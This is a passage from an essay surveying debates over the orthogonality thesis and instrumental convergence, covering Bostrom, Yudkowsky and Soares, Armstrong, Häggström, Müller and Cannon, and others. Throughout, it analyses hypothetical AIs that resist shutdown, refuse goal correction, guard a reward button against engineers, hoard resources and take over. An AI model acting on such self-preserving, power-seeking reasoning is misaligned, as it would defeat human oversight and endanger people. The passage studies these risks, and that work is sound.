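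In the greenhouse example, the scoring rule and the predictions are both about temperature, but real cases may lack this convenient match. Taylor argues that a mind may replace its basic concepts as it learns more, and that a goal stated in the old concepts may not carry over. Temperature survives such a change quite well, because a physicist who thinks in terms of moving molecules can still calculate it from their average energy. A mind that wanted phlogiston, the substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off, would have no clear goal once it learned from modern chemistry that phlogiston doesn't exist. Taylor thinks that paperclips are a natural category mainly for minds of about human intelligence, and she knows of no satisfactory general way to translate an old goal into new concepts. A goal about titanium cubes should carry over better, because titanium is defined as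 the element whose atoms have 22 protons.

### What a free choice of goals might cost

Listing every plan soon becomes impractical. Over twenty hours, the greenhouse controller would have to compare 2^20, or 1,048,576, plans. An engineer might instead train a program to set the heater directly from the current temperature, without planning. This program would be much faster, but it would have learned only settings that suit tomatoes, so it would keep tulips too warm.

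The AI researcher Beren Millidge makes this argument about AI in general in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). Reinforcement learning that uses a model of the world can keep the model, the planner and the reward apart, like *M*, the search and *U* in the greenhouse. Much reinforcement learning is "model-free", which means it trains a network to directly produce good actions or estimates of how good they are. The network takes little compute to run, but it may perform badly if the reward changes. It may never have learned facts that didn't matter for the old reward, and no later adjustment can recover facts it never learned. A mind ready to pursue any goal would have to keep learning things that were useless for its present one. Millidge therefore expects most systems to give up some of that flexibility.

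There is some practical support for this trade-off. In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) note that recent model-based methods perform impressively across many different tests but are more complex and slower to run. However, they study how well one method can learn many tasks separately, not whether a single agent can change goals while it is running.

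In a fuller version of his essay, Millidge says his argument is only about whether an AI can switch goals while it is running, not whether one can be built for any goal. One reader had always taken the ability to build an AI for any goal to be the core of the thesis, and I think most of its defenders would agree. A machine built to make cubes from the start could specialise in cubes and avoid the overhead of being able to switch. If anything, Millidge's argument is discouraging for people who hope to train a capable system first and give it good values afterwards.

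Taylor's case against the strong form is about how long a program one would need. She takes the strong form to imply that

$$L(\text{agent})\approx L(\text{intelligence})+L(\text{goal})+c$$

where *L* is the length of the code and *c* is a constant. If some goals can reuse machinery that the mind already has, an agent with one of those goals needs less code than the formula predicts. Under a standard way of assigning probabilities to programs, each bit saved doubles the probability, so a saving of 10 bits makes an agent about a thousand times more probable. Nobody builds AI by drawing programs from that lottery, so the calculation shows only that some combinations may be more natural than others.

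Heylighen thinks an intelligence without human values could be impractical, because those values direct attention to what is relevant. Without them, it would have to search through an impossibly large number of options. But an engineer who makes cubes for money knows what is relevant to making them, and a machine might learn this from her without sharing any of her values.

In comments below the Arbital entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to readers who had given the thesis a 99% probability. Yudkowsky asked whether a paperclip-making mind that was 95% as efficient as any rival would be enough for the thesis to hold. Christiano had assumed that the thesis required the efficiency gap to shrink towards zero, but said that 99% was far too confident even if 50% efficiency counted. A mind's goal can make it less efficient. For example, a complicated goal takes up storage,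 and an agent may have to work constantly to stop its internal processes from pursuing other goals.

He did not think a small handicap would matter much. If two projects are racing and their productivity typically varies by a factor of two, a project with a 5% disadvantage still wins about 48% of the time. He also thought human values were much more likely than paperclips to carry such a handicap. It would be bad news if the strong form failed in that way.

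### Armstrong's argument from ideal agents

Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. Any measurable goal can supply such a signal, so every measurable goal has an ideal agent that pursues it. No computer could run AIXI, and even its computable versions need impractical amounts of computing power. Armstrong therefore imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design a machine that would fit into the real world and pursue the same goal. The agent would design the most effective machine possible, and he takes that machine to be the intelligent agent he was looking for.

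The last step is open to question, because the most effective machine possible might still not be very good. If wanting cubes interfered with thinking, even a perfect designer could not prevent that. Armstrong replies by listing what a sceptic would have to believe: that a human society with a million years and a strong incentive would fail to design an efficient cube-maker, that no course of reinforcement learning and no evolutionary pressure could ever produce one, and that a wealthy society that badly wanted cubes could not succeed in making them. He thinks the last of these runs counter to everything we know about human nature. He admits that most of these claims follow from the sceptic's original denial, so they are not separate evidence against it, but they do make it look harder to defend.

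Yudkowsky points out another limitation of AIXI. Its computable version can care only about what reaches its senses, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to rework to care about diamonds out in the world. An ideal agent with a cube counter would aim for a high count, which it might get without making any cubes. AIXI is therefore not a workable design for the goal of making cubes, but this doesn't refute the weak form, which requires only that some workable design exist for each goal.

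Armstrong's argument about superhuman machines that people might build relies on an "oracle", an AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If an oracle were connected to a human-level AI whose goal is to make as many cubes as possible, that AI could ask which action would lead to the most cubes and then take it. Together, the two would act as a superintelligence with the same goal. Anyone who denies that such a superintelligence is possible must also deny that an oracle is possible. Armstrong doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for machines that humans could build, but he finds it more plausible that superintelligences couldn't have some kinds of goal than that they would all end up with the same few.

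### With or without Hume

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Knowing that it is raining doesn't make you take an umbrella unless you also want to stay dry. If Hume was right, a mind could learn every fact and still want only cubes. Yudkowsky adds that "Which plan yields the most cubes?" is a question of fact, and that a cube-maker never has to ask any other kind of question.

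Some philosophers think that certain beliefs, perhaps beliefs about right and wrong, can motivate action by themselves. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis could still be true if they are right. A stronger desire might override a motivating belief, as often happens when a smoker believes she ought to stop. A mind might become extremely intelligent without forming such beliefs. Or it might work so differently from ours that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

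The philosopher John Danaher notes in *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) that Bostrom answers critics by saying that final goals could be stable and overwhelming. This won't persuade a sceptic who doubts that a superintelligence could have an overwhelming desire for cubes. Bostrom's point about missing beliefs is harder to dismiss, because he counts only skill at prediction and planning as intelligence. He borrows an example from Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational, and Bostrom doesn't dispute this. But the man might still be very good at scheduling dental appointments to suit his preference. A machine might likewise lack some part of full rationality and still be very good at getting what it wants.

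### Possible and likely

Critics of the thesis most often complain that its defenders prove a dangerous mind is possible and then talk as if they had shown it is likely. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel made an early version of this complaint in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), a written debate with Luke Muehlhauser, who at the time ran the Singularity Institute, MIRI's predecessor. Goertzel allowed that the thesis might be true, but asked who cared about possibility "in principle". He proposed an "Interdependency Thesis" instead, which holds that in practice, minds at different levels of intelligence will have very different probabilities of having each goal.

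Both theses could be true. If people built a thousand superintelligences, and 999 were devoted to human welfare while one made cubes, Bostrom's thesis would still hold, as it would if the numbers were reversed.

Bostrom remarked that a machine that cares only about the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. This claim about difficulty doesn't follow from the orthogonality thesis, and Goertzel could fairly challenge it. He thought pi was such a simple goal that a superintelligence connected to the real world would very likely end up pursuing something less idiotic. A reader answered that plenty of people have happily spent their working lives on pi. Muehlhauser replied that human wants are complex and fragile, so a superhuman AI would almost certainly aim at something other than what humans want. His argument is separate from the orthogonality thesis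 because it depends on how hard human values are to specify.

Defenders answer that the thesis was only ever about which designs are possible. Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy in practice. Yudkowsky says it has no bearing on whether any researcher would want to build a paperclip-maker. He thinks it matters because it means people could build a nice AI, but if they try and fail, the AI won't become nice on its own. In *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise accept that any method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others. They do believe present methods favour weird and unintended preferences, but they argue for that separately.

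This answer is correct as far as the definition goes, but it doesn't justify concluding that a superintelligence will almost certainly be hostile because very few of the countless possible goals are good for humans. That reasoning treats building an AI as a random draw from the space of goals. Armstrong himself notes that the first such machines will come from particular teams using particular methods and aiming at a narrow range of goals. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning that intelligence won't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses the thesis with similar restraint, to argue that nobody should be extremely confident in advance that a very capable system will lack a dangerous aim.

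Rejecting the strong form wouldn't remove the need for that caution. Wei Dai, commenting on Taylor's essay, wrote that alignment seems as important as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which are ours.

Large language models clearly don't get their goals at random. One reader of Millidge's essay suggested that they can pursue any goal a human might plausibly have, because those goals appear in their training text. Heylighen goes further, saying that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them because they absorb human values along with knowledge. These arguments suggest that current training makes some goals much more likely than others, but not that a cube-maker is impossible. They also don't show how far a model acts on the values it has learned.

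## Would a superintelligence see that its goal is pointless and drop it?

A superintelligent AI that makes titanium cubes could read every philosopher who has asked what makes a life worthwhile. It could also work out that its goal of making cubes came only from an accident in its training. People who find such an AI implausible usually expect it to give up cubes then. Most defenders of the orthogonality thesis agree that it could do all this, but they expect it to keep making cubes.

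### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose the cube-maker considers replacing its goal with human happiness. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would judge the change by the goal it has now. It expects to make a quadrillion cubes if it keeps that goal, and perhaps two thousand if it changes, for people who like them as paperweights. It will change only if

$$E[U_{\text{now}}\mid\text{change}]>E[U_{\text{now}}\mid\text{keep}]$$

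where *U*<sub>now</sub> counts cubes, so it declines.

The mathematician Olle Häggström tells the same story about a paperclip-maker that considers preserving ecosystems instead. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a cube-maker that completely understood itself and was free to rewrite any part of itself would still make only the changes that led to more cubes. On their account, it isn't mistaken about what it should pursue, because it isn't trying to answer that question.

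People do give up pointless pursuits. A man might spend ten years building a cathedral out of matchsticks and then decide he has been wasting his time, perhaps because he hardly sees his children, nobody asks to look at the cathedral, or he no longer enjoys building it. In each case he is judging the cathedral by something else he wants, such as company, admiration or pleasure. An AI that only wants to make cubes has nothing else to judge them by. It can't even get bored with them unless it also cares about avoiding boredom.

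In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung considers the objection that humans revise their final goals, so a superintelligence might too. He replies that human final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which people can't reason themselves out of. He also replies that machines may differ from humans, because training may fix a machine's goals by a process unrelated to its reasoning. The first reply seems to overlook that many people care about justice or music for its own sake, and that some of them come to care less after thinking about it. The second is more promising, but it depends on how developers build the machine.

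Häggström suggests that human flexibility about goals may be a symptom of confusion. We don't clearly know what our final goals are, or whether we have any, so we try one after another until something suits us. A superintelligence would know what it wanted. His closest human example is a heroin addict who robs his mother to pay for the next shot. The example is awkward because many addicts wish they didn't want heroin, while the cube-maker doesn't wish it didn't want cubes.

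The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why so intelligent a machine couldn't see past its narrow goal and recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that such a machine's goal would never have been to maximise paperclips, but to make them until it found something worthier. That may be true by definition, but we can't use it to work out which goal a real machine has. Until they find something worthier, machines with either goal make the same number of paperclips, just as both versions of Ruth study the same rook endings.

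A paperclip-maker would change its goal if doing so led to more paperclips. Häggström imagines a stronger AI that can read its code and orders it to start preserving ecosystems. The stronger AI threatens to smash the paperclip-maker and every paperclip it comes across if it refuses, and promises to build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise, if it obeys. Obeying would lead to more paperclips, so the paperclip-maker rewrites its goal. Häggström notes that this works under the two classical theories of rational choice but apparently not under functional decision theory, a newer and more controversial theory whose supporters want agents to be immune to this kind of blackmail.

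### Letting a goal go

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) accept that keeping a goal usually helps an agent achieve it, but they deny that abandoning a goal would be irrational. In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight. She doesn't press it. She paints on the first day, while she wants a blue wall, and stops on the second, when she no longer does. They argue that she never fails to do what a goal she has at the time requires.

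A critic replied that there is such a time. When she decides on the first day not to press the button, she still wants the wall finished, which requires pressing it.

Who is right depends on what kind of wanting this is. A man who is hungry for cake can happily take a pill that removes his appetite, because he won't miss the cake. A mother who wants her son to be safe would refuse a pill that made her stop caring about him. He would be less safe, and it is no comfort to her now that she wouldn't mind later. In a discussion of the paper, one commenter put the difference into symbols. Let *V*<sub>t</sub> be what an agent values at time *t*, and *s*<sub>t</sub> the state of the world at that time. The mother maximises the first of these sums, and an agent that judged each day by whatever it valued on that day would maximise the second:

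$$\sum_t V_0(s_t)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\sum_t V_t(s_t)$$

The commenter pointed out that the second kind of agent would want to rewrite itself at once, if it could, to have very easy goals.

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis generally mean the mother's kind of wanting, and an agent that wants cubes in that way does have a reason to keep its goal. The argument in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* doesn't exclude such agents. In the discussion of the paper, one of its authors agreed that future AIs might plausibly be like this, but said that this is an extra assumption. Omohundro and Bostrom had hoped to draw conclusions about any likely superintelligence, however alien.

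### When the old goal gives no answer

A machine can use its present goal to judge a new one only if the present goal gives it a reason to prefer one future over another, and sometimes it doesn't. For example, an assistant might want both to make cubes and to obey its owner, but its design might not specify how many cubes would justify disobeying. If the owner tells it to stop making cubes, it has to choose between the two goals, and it can't use either one to decide without assuming that goal should take priority. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon observe that people often reflect on their goals because two of them conflict.

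Taylor argued that vague goals can drift. A machine that wants to preserve forests may decide that a plantation of identical spruces counts as a forest, and cut down ancient woodland to plant more spruce. It would see this as clarifying its goal, so its reluctance to change the goal wouldn't stop it.

A goal can also rest on a false belief about the world. Suppose a machine's only goal is to save as many souls as possible, and it concludes that there are no souls. Every future now scores zero whether or not it keeps the goal, so it loses nothing by changing it. But if it allows even one chance in a thousand that souls exist, futures in which it tries to save them score higher, and it goes back to trying. Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, argues that a general AI may well modify its final goal as its understanding of the world develops. Totschnig (2019) had already argued that an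 artificial agent could in principle be autonomous in the philosophical sense, which rules out having a predetermined and unchangeable goal.

These cases show that a mind's goals could change as it reflects, but they give no reason to expect the new goals to be better. The soul-saver could adopt any new goal. Anyone who expects a machine to replace a worthless goal with a worthwhile one needs to explain why reflection would have that effect.

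### The appeal to moral truth

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. If they are right, a clever machine might discover what is worth doing in the same way that it discovers new theorems. This objection to the orthogonality thesis has three premises:

1. There are moral truths of this kind.
2. A superintelligence would find them.
3. Finding them would move it to act on them, even at the expense of its present goal.

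Häggström, who is sceptical, calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

The case for the first premise starts with desires that seem mistaken in themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a madman whose strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war, and who knows that pressing a certain button will do it. According to theories that derive what we ought to do from our desires, he ought to intend to press it. If that conclusion is absurd, there must be a standard for judging desires that doesn't depend on our having them.

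Opponents reply that people can condemn the madman without believing in such a standard. Häggström quotes the philosopher Simon Blackburn, who says he is as certain as any realist that stomping on babies is wrong, and that realism often amounts to "little more than thumping the table". Yudkowsky and Soares think that even our deepest sense that happiness is valuable in itself is a fact about how humans see the world, not about minds in general.

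The second premise is easier to defend if the first is true. Ethics is one of the domains in which a superintelligence would outdo people, and a mind can discover truths it can't see or touch, as people do in mathematics. Dung also discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. Railton's evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, an AI that understood the world well would normally understand morality well too.

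But ethics may differ from mathematics in an important way. A mathematician who assumes that 7 is even will soon contradict herself, while a machine that believes only cubes matter may never run into a contradiction, however long it thinks. It therefore can't rely on consistency to find moral truths. It would need some other way of recognising them, and realists disagree about what that could be.

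Even a machine that knew every moral truth might not care about them. Häggström imagines a Go-playing superintelligence that works out that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments. It proceeds anyway because it wants to win at Go. Dung makes the same point about Railton's argument. The orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from skill at moral reasoning, so a paperclip-making AI could write excellent ethics papers without wanting to follow their advice.

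The third premise therefore needs something like *motivational internalism*, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motivation to do it. Internalists say that motivation is part of what a moral judgement is, and there is a good case for this view. If someone tells you every week that she ought to visit her father, but never feels any inclination to go, you may start to doubt that she means it.

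Critics point to amoralists, people who know what morality requires but are unmoved by it. Some psychopaths may be like this. Many internalists therefore accept only a weaker version of their view, in which moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a cube-maker might be neither. Many also allow that other motives can outweigh the moral one, as a smoker's craving can outweigh the wish to quit. A cube-maker might therefore feel some reluctance to kill people and still use their atoms.

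In his main reply, Dung grants even the strong version of internalism, in which moral judgements always motivate. He argues that internalism is a claim about what we should count as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what will happen to a mind that studies ethics. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. A strong internalist would say that it hadn't made a sincere moral judgement, but it would have killed everyone all the same. It may have used "wrong" as an anthropologist uses "taboo", to report what other people avoid.

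This seems decisive against anyone who argues from the meaning of "moral judgement" that a superintelligence would be safe. A moral realist could make a bolder claim about how minds work, for example that any mind that fully understood what agony is like would want it to stop. Dung's point about definitions wouldn't refute that claim. But the evidence for it comes from humans and animals, who already want their own pain to stop without doing any philosophy.

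Philosophers are divided on these premises. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists, who study the nature of moral claims, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Only 41% favoured internalism, while 45% favoured externalism, the view that moral judgements don't necessarily motivate people. If answers to the two questions were independent, about 27% would be both realists and internalists. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower.

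Even if all three premises held, people might not be safe. Häggström recalls a passage in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* about the possibility that the true morality requires as much pleasure as possible. In that case, a moral machine would replace us with something that produces pleasure more efficiently than human brains do. Bostrom suggested setting aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and using the other hundred billion or so galaxies to produce pleasure, but a machine certain of its morality would have no reason to accept this compromise.

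Häggström concludes that the objection should lower our estimate of the danger, but not to zero. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe if any of the three premises is false, and no chance if all three are true. If she thinks there is a 20% chance that all three are true, her overall estimate falls from 10% to 8%.

### Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocation

Müller and Cannon base their objection on the logic of the argument for AI risk rather than on moral realism. They reconstruct the argument with two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk. They think the first premise is true of general intelligence and the second of instrumental intelligence, which would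 make the argument invalid because "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises. The old joke that a sandwich is better than a long holiday, because a sandwich is better than nothing and nothing is better than a long holiday, makes the same mistake with the word "nothing".

They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders. The general must keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. AlphaGo is like the soldier. It never considers anything outside the game, which is why it can be superhuman at Go and harmless. To be dangerous, a machine must be able to step outside its task. An adult playing chess with a small child can do this, by seeing that the point is for both of them to enjoy the game and letting the child win.

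Müller and Cannon then imagine a far more powerful system called AlphaGo+++. In the usual stories, it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", or decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, but apparently it could not think that some things matter more than winning at Go, or that keeping a promise is better than breaking one. They call this limit on its insights arbitrary. In their view, a defender of the thesis must say that such a machine can't reflect on its goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the result. They say all four conflict with the fact that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

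Häggström rejects the first and last of these options. A superintelligence that couldn't reflect on its goals would be less capable than a person, and a goal it didn't act on wouldn't be its goal. He leaves open how often it would reflect, but he argues that it would hardly ever revise its final goal, because it would judge any revision by the goal it already had.

He also thinks that "accessible" is ambiguous. A thought may be accessible to a machine in the weak sense that the machine can consider whether it is true, or in the strong sense that the machine can conclude that it is true. AlphaGo+++ could consider any thought a human can. But greater intelligence makes some conclusions less accessible, such as that the moon is made of green cheese, because they are false. For a machine whose utility is the number of Go games it wins, "killing all humans has negative utility" is also false if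 their deaths make no difference to that number.

This works for "utility", which is a technical term, but less well for "better". Someone who says it is better to keep a promise doesn't usually mean that keeping it wins more games of Go. This difficulty leads Häggström to moral realism. He also admits that his reply to Lindenfors was a little circular, because it assumed that a mind can have a stable goal of making paperclips, which the realist denies.

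There is still a principled way to draw the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. The machine has a reason to *act* on a thought if the thought bears on how many games it will win, as the thought of being turned off does. The honour of winning fairly matters to the machine only because an opponent who values it might refuse a bribe. The machine can understand honour well enough to predict this without caring about honour itself. So the charge of equivocation fails. "Superintelligence" can have the same broad meaning in both premises, including skill at ethics, and the second premise is then disputed but not ambiguous.

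Häggström's other claim, that all intelligence is instrumental, is less convincing. He says he would be hard-pressed to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. But an ability that serves one goal can also lead to others. A boy who learns to read so that he can follow football results may end up loving novels. Whether a machine would develop new goals in this way as it learned to look beyond its task depends partly on how it learns, and neither side can settle that by defining intelligence.

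Müller and Cannon consider two ways to repair the argument, and doubt both. The first is to assume that no goal is better than any other, but they complain that people who worry about AI have neither stated nor defended this assumption. Häggström replies that he doesn't need it, since he is highly sceptical of moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day. The second is to assume that a machine could see what is right and feel no motivation to do it. Müller and Cannon think anyone who assumed this could do without the orthogonality thesis, but Dung reads the thesis as already allowing for such a machine.

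Dung says that to undermine the thesis, a critic would have to show that a mind needs particular final goals to have, or to learn, certain abilities. He thinks reinforcement learning gives some evidence against such a need, because developers can train systems to excel at collecting almost any reward, even a reward for circling endlessly in a video game. He leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the wide range of abilities that a superintelligence would need.

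### Selection for intelligence

Häggström, following a suggestion from Armstrong, pictures a machine's goal as a point that may move through a space of possible goals as the machine revises it. The point could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but would always end up at the true morality if the Tall Order is right. There could also be only a few resting places, or none. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay from April 2026, proposes a single destination other than morality, arguing that competition favours minds that value intelligence for its own sake.

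The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip-maker is possible, and that a machine can understand human morality without adopting it. It disputes the expectation that such a goal would survive training, self-modification and competition. As a paperclip-maker learned more physics, it would have to keep redefining "paperclip" to fit its new picture of the world. It would also have to refuse changes to itself that made its motives more adaptable, all while competing with systems that pursued greater capability directly and had none of these burdens. The essay draws on the philosopher Nick Land, who held that drives such as gaining resources begin as means and become ends. As weak evidence, it cites humans, whose urge to explore the next valley has developed into a drive to map the cosmic microwave background.

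A small disadvantage can matter a great deal in a long competition. If two systems start at the same size, and one grows by 10% a year and the other by 9%, the faster-growing one will be about two and a half times as large as the other after a century and more than 9,000 times as large after a thousand years.

The usual answer is that a clever paperclip-maker wouldn't fall behind, because it could put everything into research and growth while it had rivals and start on paperclips afterwards. The essay grants that a machine can do science without valuing science for itself, but doubts that its motives would survive such long competitive pressure. The argument therefore depends on how much the paperclip goal would slow the machine down, which the essay doesn't estimate. The effect may be small, since a paperclip-maker busy conquering the galaxy might rarely need to think about the exact definition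 of a paperclip.

The competition might also end early, which the essay calls the strongest objection. A system with a silly goal could gain a decisive lead, disable all its rivals and then pursue that goal unopposed. The essay argues that the system would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and guard against threats it couldn't foresee. That is true, but a machine can use intelligence constantly and still value it only as a means.

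A commenter questioned whether selection favours intelligence. The commenter noted that ants are enormously successful, and argued that huge numbers of simple agents that copied themselves and changed quickly might beat a few very clever ones. The essayist replied that ants aren't competing with us for control of the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt.

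The essay also calls it contradictory that a machine could be reflective enough to conquer everything and never notice that its goal was an artefact of training. But the machine could notice this and still keep the goal. Most parents who learn that their love for their children evolved go on loving them. Knowing where a goal came from gives an agent a reason to drop it only if the agent also wants its goals to have a better origin.

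Defenders of the orthogonality thesis replied, as they do to other arguments about likelihood, that the thesis concerns only what someone who understood intelligence deeply could build, and such a person wouldn't have to breed minds in competition. One defender thought it trivially true that competition makes some goals more likely than others. The essay's claim is compatible with the weak form of the thesis, as its author says. It would bear on the strong form only if the goal itself were a handicap, making even a carefully designed paperclip-maker less efficient than its rivals.

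The argument deserves more attention than that reply gives it, at least as a forecast about the machines people will actually build. Parts of it are also testable. The essay lists results that would count against the argument, including capable models that keep their literal training targets while their picture of the world changes, and complex environments where agents with narrow goals routinely beat agents that pursue intelligence.

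The essay offers little comfort to anyone afraid of the cube-maker. Its author doesn't promise that the winners of such a contest would be kind, and said in the comments that the essay wasn't meant to show that peaceful coexistence was likely. A machine whose only goal was to become more intelligent would have as much use for the Earth's metal and sunlight as one whose goal was to make cubes.

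## Instrumental convergence: why different goals call for the same means

A cube-maker and a machine that only wanted to become more intelligent would both have a use for metal and sunlight, though neither would care about them for their own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis says that some means are useful for many goals in this way. Bostrom counts a means *m* as convergent if having it raises an agent's chance of achieving its goal,

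$$P(g\mid m,s)>P(g\mid \text{not }m,s)$$

for many different goals *g* and situations *s*. This allows exceptions, and Bostrom supplies plenty. It also leaves out costs. Owning a lorry would help with many of the things a household might want to do, but most households have better uses for the money.

Bostrom wanted a way to predict what a superintelligence would do. People who had successfully designed its goals, or copied them from a human brain, could predict much of its behavior from those goals. Someone who knew nothing about its goals could still make predictions by asking which means would be useful for almost any goal. He expects this method to work better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them.

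### Three unlike goals

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe three machines whose goals are digits of pi, diamond and a pressed reward button. Factories would help all three, and so would other things.

| Means | Digits of pi | Diamond | Reward button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factories | Build computers | Make artificial diamonds | Build walls and robots to guard the button |
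| Computers | Calculate digits | Design better ways to make diamond | Predict threats to the button |
| Staying in operation | More time to calculate | More time to make diamond | More time to guard the button |

The reasons for factories and for staying in operation are theirs, and the same reasoning applies to the row for computers. The button is the hardest case to explain, because holding one down takes very little effort. But the machine's goal is for the button to *stay* pressed. There is always some chance that a flood, a thief or a worried engineer will release it, and each extra wall makes that slightly less likely.

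Yudkowsky and Soares accept that factories aren't useful for every goal. They expect a real AI to have a mixture of strange goals, at least one of which would probably benefit from factories or other large-scale infrastructure. If an AI had ten goals, each with an independent 20% chance of benefiting, the chance that at least one did would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

However, the other nine goals might count against building anything. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) argues that staying in operation may serve one of an agent's goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want. Nobody can tell what the agent will do without knowing all its goals and how much weight each has. Heylighen likewise objects that convergence scenarios usually assume a single overriding goal, which evolved agents such as humans don't have.

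### Bostrom's five categories

Bostrom begins with self-preservation. An agent whose goal extends into the future can often do more for that goal if it still exists. Like the chess robot that resisted being switched off, the pi machine has a reason to keep running whether or not it values its own existence. This reasoning fails when the work would go on without the agent. If a faster machine with the same goal were ready to take over, the pi machine could expect more digits to be calculated if it shut down.

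Another common means is goal-content integrity, or keeping one's current goals. An agent that keeps its goal is more likely to go on working for it, so it usually has reason to refuse a new one, as in the cube-maker example. Bostrom thinks this matters even more to software than survival does, because a program can copy itself or move to other hardware, and a particular instance need not survive as long as something keeps pursuing the goal. In some cases, though, an agent might have reason to change its goals. An agent that nobody trusts might adopt keeping its promises as a final goal and let possible partners inspect its code to confirm the change. An agent might delete part of its utility function if that part took up a lot of storage and would almost certainly never affect a decision. It might also have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. In his 2008 talk,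 Omohundro described another case, which he credited to Carl Shulman. An agent could give itself a desire to punish anyone who harmed it, even if doing so would badly harm the agent itself, and show this desire to its rivals so that they would leave it alone.

The third category is cognitive enhancement. Clearer thinking leads to better decisions, so most agents have some reason to become more intelligent and better informed. In standard models, the value of a piece of information is how much better an agent can expect to do with it than without it. In these models the value is never negative, but it is zero if the information wouldn't change any decision. Intelligence also takes time and energy. A sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its brain. An agent with access to reliable experts might also need little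 intelligence of its own.

A more serious exception is that enhancement can conflict with goal-content integrity. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor that humans have to fear AI. Suppose a paperclip-maker builds a cleverer machine and copies its own goal into it. If the goal credits each machine only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for steel, and the newer one will win. Salib thinks an AI of roughly human ability would be clever enough to see this danger but not to remove it. He predicts that such AIs would prefer to pause improvements until they learned how to make a successor share their goals.

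Some maximisers would take the risk. Suppose a successor would calculate three times as many digits of pi if it kept the goal, and none if it didn't. A machine that maximised the expected number of digits would build it as long as the chance of losing the goal was below two-thirds. For a tenfold improvement, it would accept any chance below 90%. Salib's argument is strongest for a machine that could make the change safer by waiting, because it could then get most of the improvement without taking the risk.

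Bostrom's fourth category, technological perfection, covers more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent wants. The pi machine would benefit from faster algorithms, and the diamond-maker from presses that use less energy. But new technology takes time to develop and learn, and may not work with what the agent already has. Whether it counts as an improvement also depends on the agent's goals. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers had good reason to oppose the looms, which made their skills obsolete. Even a *singleton*, Bostrom's word for an agent with no serious rivals, might leave some technology undeveloped. A world government unsure of its stability might not want to invent tools that would help rebels.

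The last category is resource acquisition. People often accumulate far more than they need because they want to impress others. Bostrom argues that a machine without this motive would still have reason to keep acquiring resources, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including computers, backups and defences. Once a machine could build a space probe that made copies of itself, one successful launch would be enough to begin settling a large part of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use the rest to protect that planet and to calculate how best to run it. The same reasoning applies to the machine with the reward button, which cares about an even smaller place. However, expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent without easy ways of acquiring resources, and it may be impossible if rivals have already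 taken everything within reach.

### Omohundro's earlier list

Bostrom built on the list of "drives" that Omohundro published in 2008. Most of the items match:

| Bostrom | Omohundro |
|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Self-protection |
| Goal-content integrity | Protecting the utility function |
| Cognitive enhancement | Self-modelling, self-improvement and more rational choice |
| Technological perfection | Using resources efficiently |
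| Resource acquisition | Acquiring resources |
| No separate category | Clarifying goals; protecting the system that measures utility |

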